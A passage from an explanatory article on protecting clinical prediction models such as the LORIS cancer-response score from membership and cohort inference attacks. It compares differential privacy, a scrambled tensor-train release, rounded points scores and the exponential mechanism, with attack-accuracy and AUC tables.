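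| Model | Attack with labels | Attack with probabilities | Attack with parameters | AUC for response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no defense | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| ε = 100 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| ε = 10 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| ε = 1 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Tensor train | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Neural network, no defense | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
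| ε ≈ 10 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| ε ≈ 1 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Tensor train | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

At an ε of 1, both the attack on the logistic regression and the model itself did little better than guessing. At an ε of 10, the model was almost as good as the original, but the attack was still right 64% to 78% of the time. The model's performance here is for patients in the training data, but it was nearly the same for the 515 test patients, on whom models trained on the main cohort alone had AUCs of 0.57 at an ε of 1, 0.73 at 10, and 0.75 without noise.

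The noise has a large effect because there are so few patients. Hiding one person takes the same amount of noise however many others there are, so it matters much less in a study of 50,000 people. The noise also made the model harder to use, because at an ε of 10 a higher score no longer always meant a higher chance of response. Doctors rely on that relationship when they rank patients.

The attack looks for whole cohorts, and differential privacy protects groups less than individuals. For a group of k people, the limit uses k × ε in place of ε. Even at an ε of 0.1, that comes to 96 for the 964-patient cohort, so the guarantee doesn't cover those patients as a group. The attack failed at that setting because the noise had wiped out nearly everything in the model, including what made it useful.

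### Hiding the parameters inside an open file

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues propose a different defense, which replaces the finished model with a tensor train. A tensor train is a chain of small tables of numbers, one for each input, that the software multiplies together to make a prediction.

1. The owner queries the original model and rounds its answers. In the strictest version, every probability becomes one of only two values.
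2. Software builds a chain that reproduces the rounded answers.
3. It scrambles the chain. Many different tables give the same predictions, just as 2 × 3 and 4 × 1.5 both make 6, so the software can swap in a random equivalent set.

The scrambled tables provably contain nothing that an attacker couldn't learn from the predictions, so someone who downloads the file can learn no more than someone who can send unlimited queries. Attacks on the scrambled numbers did no better than guessing.

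That guarantee does not cover the predictions. Although the software built the chain from two values, the chain still returns finely graded probabilities. Using these, the attack on the strictest version made from a logistic regression was right 82% of the time. An attacker who knew that the underlying model was a logistic regression could also rebuild approximate coefficients from the predictions, which produced the 0.75 in the table. Private training at an ε of 10 had a lower attack score from probabilities (0.78) than the chain and a higher AUC (0.73 compared with 0.68). For the neural network, however, the tensor train was harder to attack and slightly more accurate than the private network at an ε of about 10.

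The researchers built each logistic regression's chain by querying the model with the records of 50 patients from its training data. The chain might therefore contain information about those patients that the original model didn't. An owner could avoid this by using invented records, but the researchers didn't test how well that works.

Doctors can't read the tables directly, but software can use them to calculate how much each feature matters. The results closely matched the original coefficients. The software can also do this separately for each cancer type. For pancreatic cancer, no feature seemed to matter, because none of the pancreatic cancer patients in the main cohort had responded to treatment. This result is useful for checking the model, but anyone who knows that a particular pancreatic cancer patient was in the cohort can infer from it that her treatment failed.

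### Cheaper measures

Rounding the weights to whole points barely reduces the score's accuracy. It disrupts the equations that recover a missing record and leaves the score only a few bits to store information. But ordinary rounding doesn't guarantee privacy. If a weight is 1.49 without Anna's record and 1.51 with it, including her record changes the published weight from 1 to 2. An attacker who has everyone else's records can calculate both versions and see which one the hospital published. Most patients wouldn't change any weight, but a patient who does is fully exposed to this attacker.

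A hospital can fix this by adding noise before it rounds, because the rounding is then post-processing. It can also use the exponential mechanism, which chooses the whole score at random but strongly favors accurate ones. The chance of picking a score is proportional to e^(ε × number of patients it classifies correctly / 2).

The earlier example of six weights between −5 and 5 allowed 1,771,561 scores. A standard result says that, 95% of the time, the chosen score will classify at most

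(2 / ε) × (ln 1,771,561 + ln 20) ≈ 35 / ε

fewer patients correctly than the best score. With 4,772 patients and an ε of 1, that is 0.7% of them. If the hospital also picks its six items from 50 candidates by this method, the loss is at most 68 patients, or 1.4%. The same formula for a network with a million parameters allows a loss of tens of millions of patients, so it promises nothing. With a small enough model, then, strong privacy can be cheap, although a hospital with only 964 patients could still lose 3.6% with the six items fixed.

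Hospitals publish the risk for each total of a points score as well as the weights. If only one patient ever scored 7, a published risk of 100% reveals that she had seizures. The hospital needs to either add noise to each of these percentages too or merge the rarest totals into one group.

Using fewer features reduces the number of weights that can carry information. It helps less if one of the remaining features splits patients into small groups, as cancer type does in LORIS.

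Releasing only one model prevents an attacker from comparing versions, which is how Bertran and colleagues recovered deleted records, but it doesn't protect the version the hospital releases. Differential privacy makes the privacy loss from further releases explicit. The privacy budgets add up, so five models with an ε of 1 each can have a combined ε of 5. Averaging the models doesn't help, since it cancels out some of the noise.

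People in small groups gain the least from all these less demanding measures, because few other patients resemble them. In an experiment by Truex and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of the people in the census data had high incomes. As the decision tree grew deeper, the membership attack worked increasingly better on this group than on people overall.

Differential privacy protects small groups as strictly as everyone else, but it makes predictions for them less accurate. In the LORIS experiments, private training at an ε of 10 lowered the AUC from 0.75 to 0.73 on the 515 test patients, and from 0.75 to 0.64 on the 35 patients with rare tumors. The hospital can't avoid this by tuning the noise, because a model can't learn something specific from one unusual patient without depending on her record. It can pool its records with other hospitals, so that each rare group is larger and the same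 noise does less harm.
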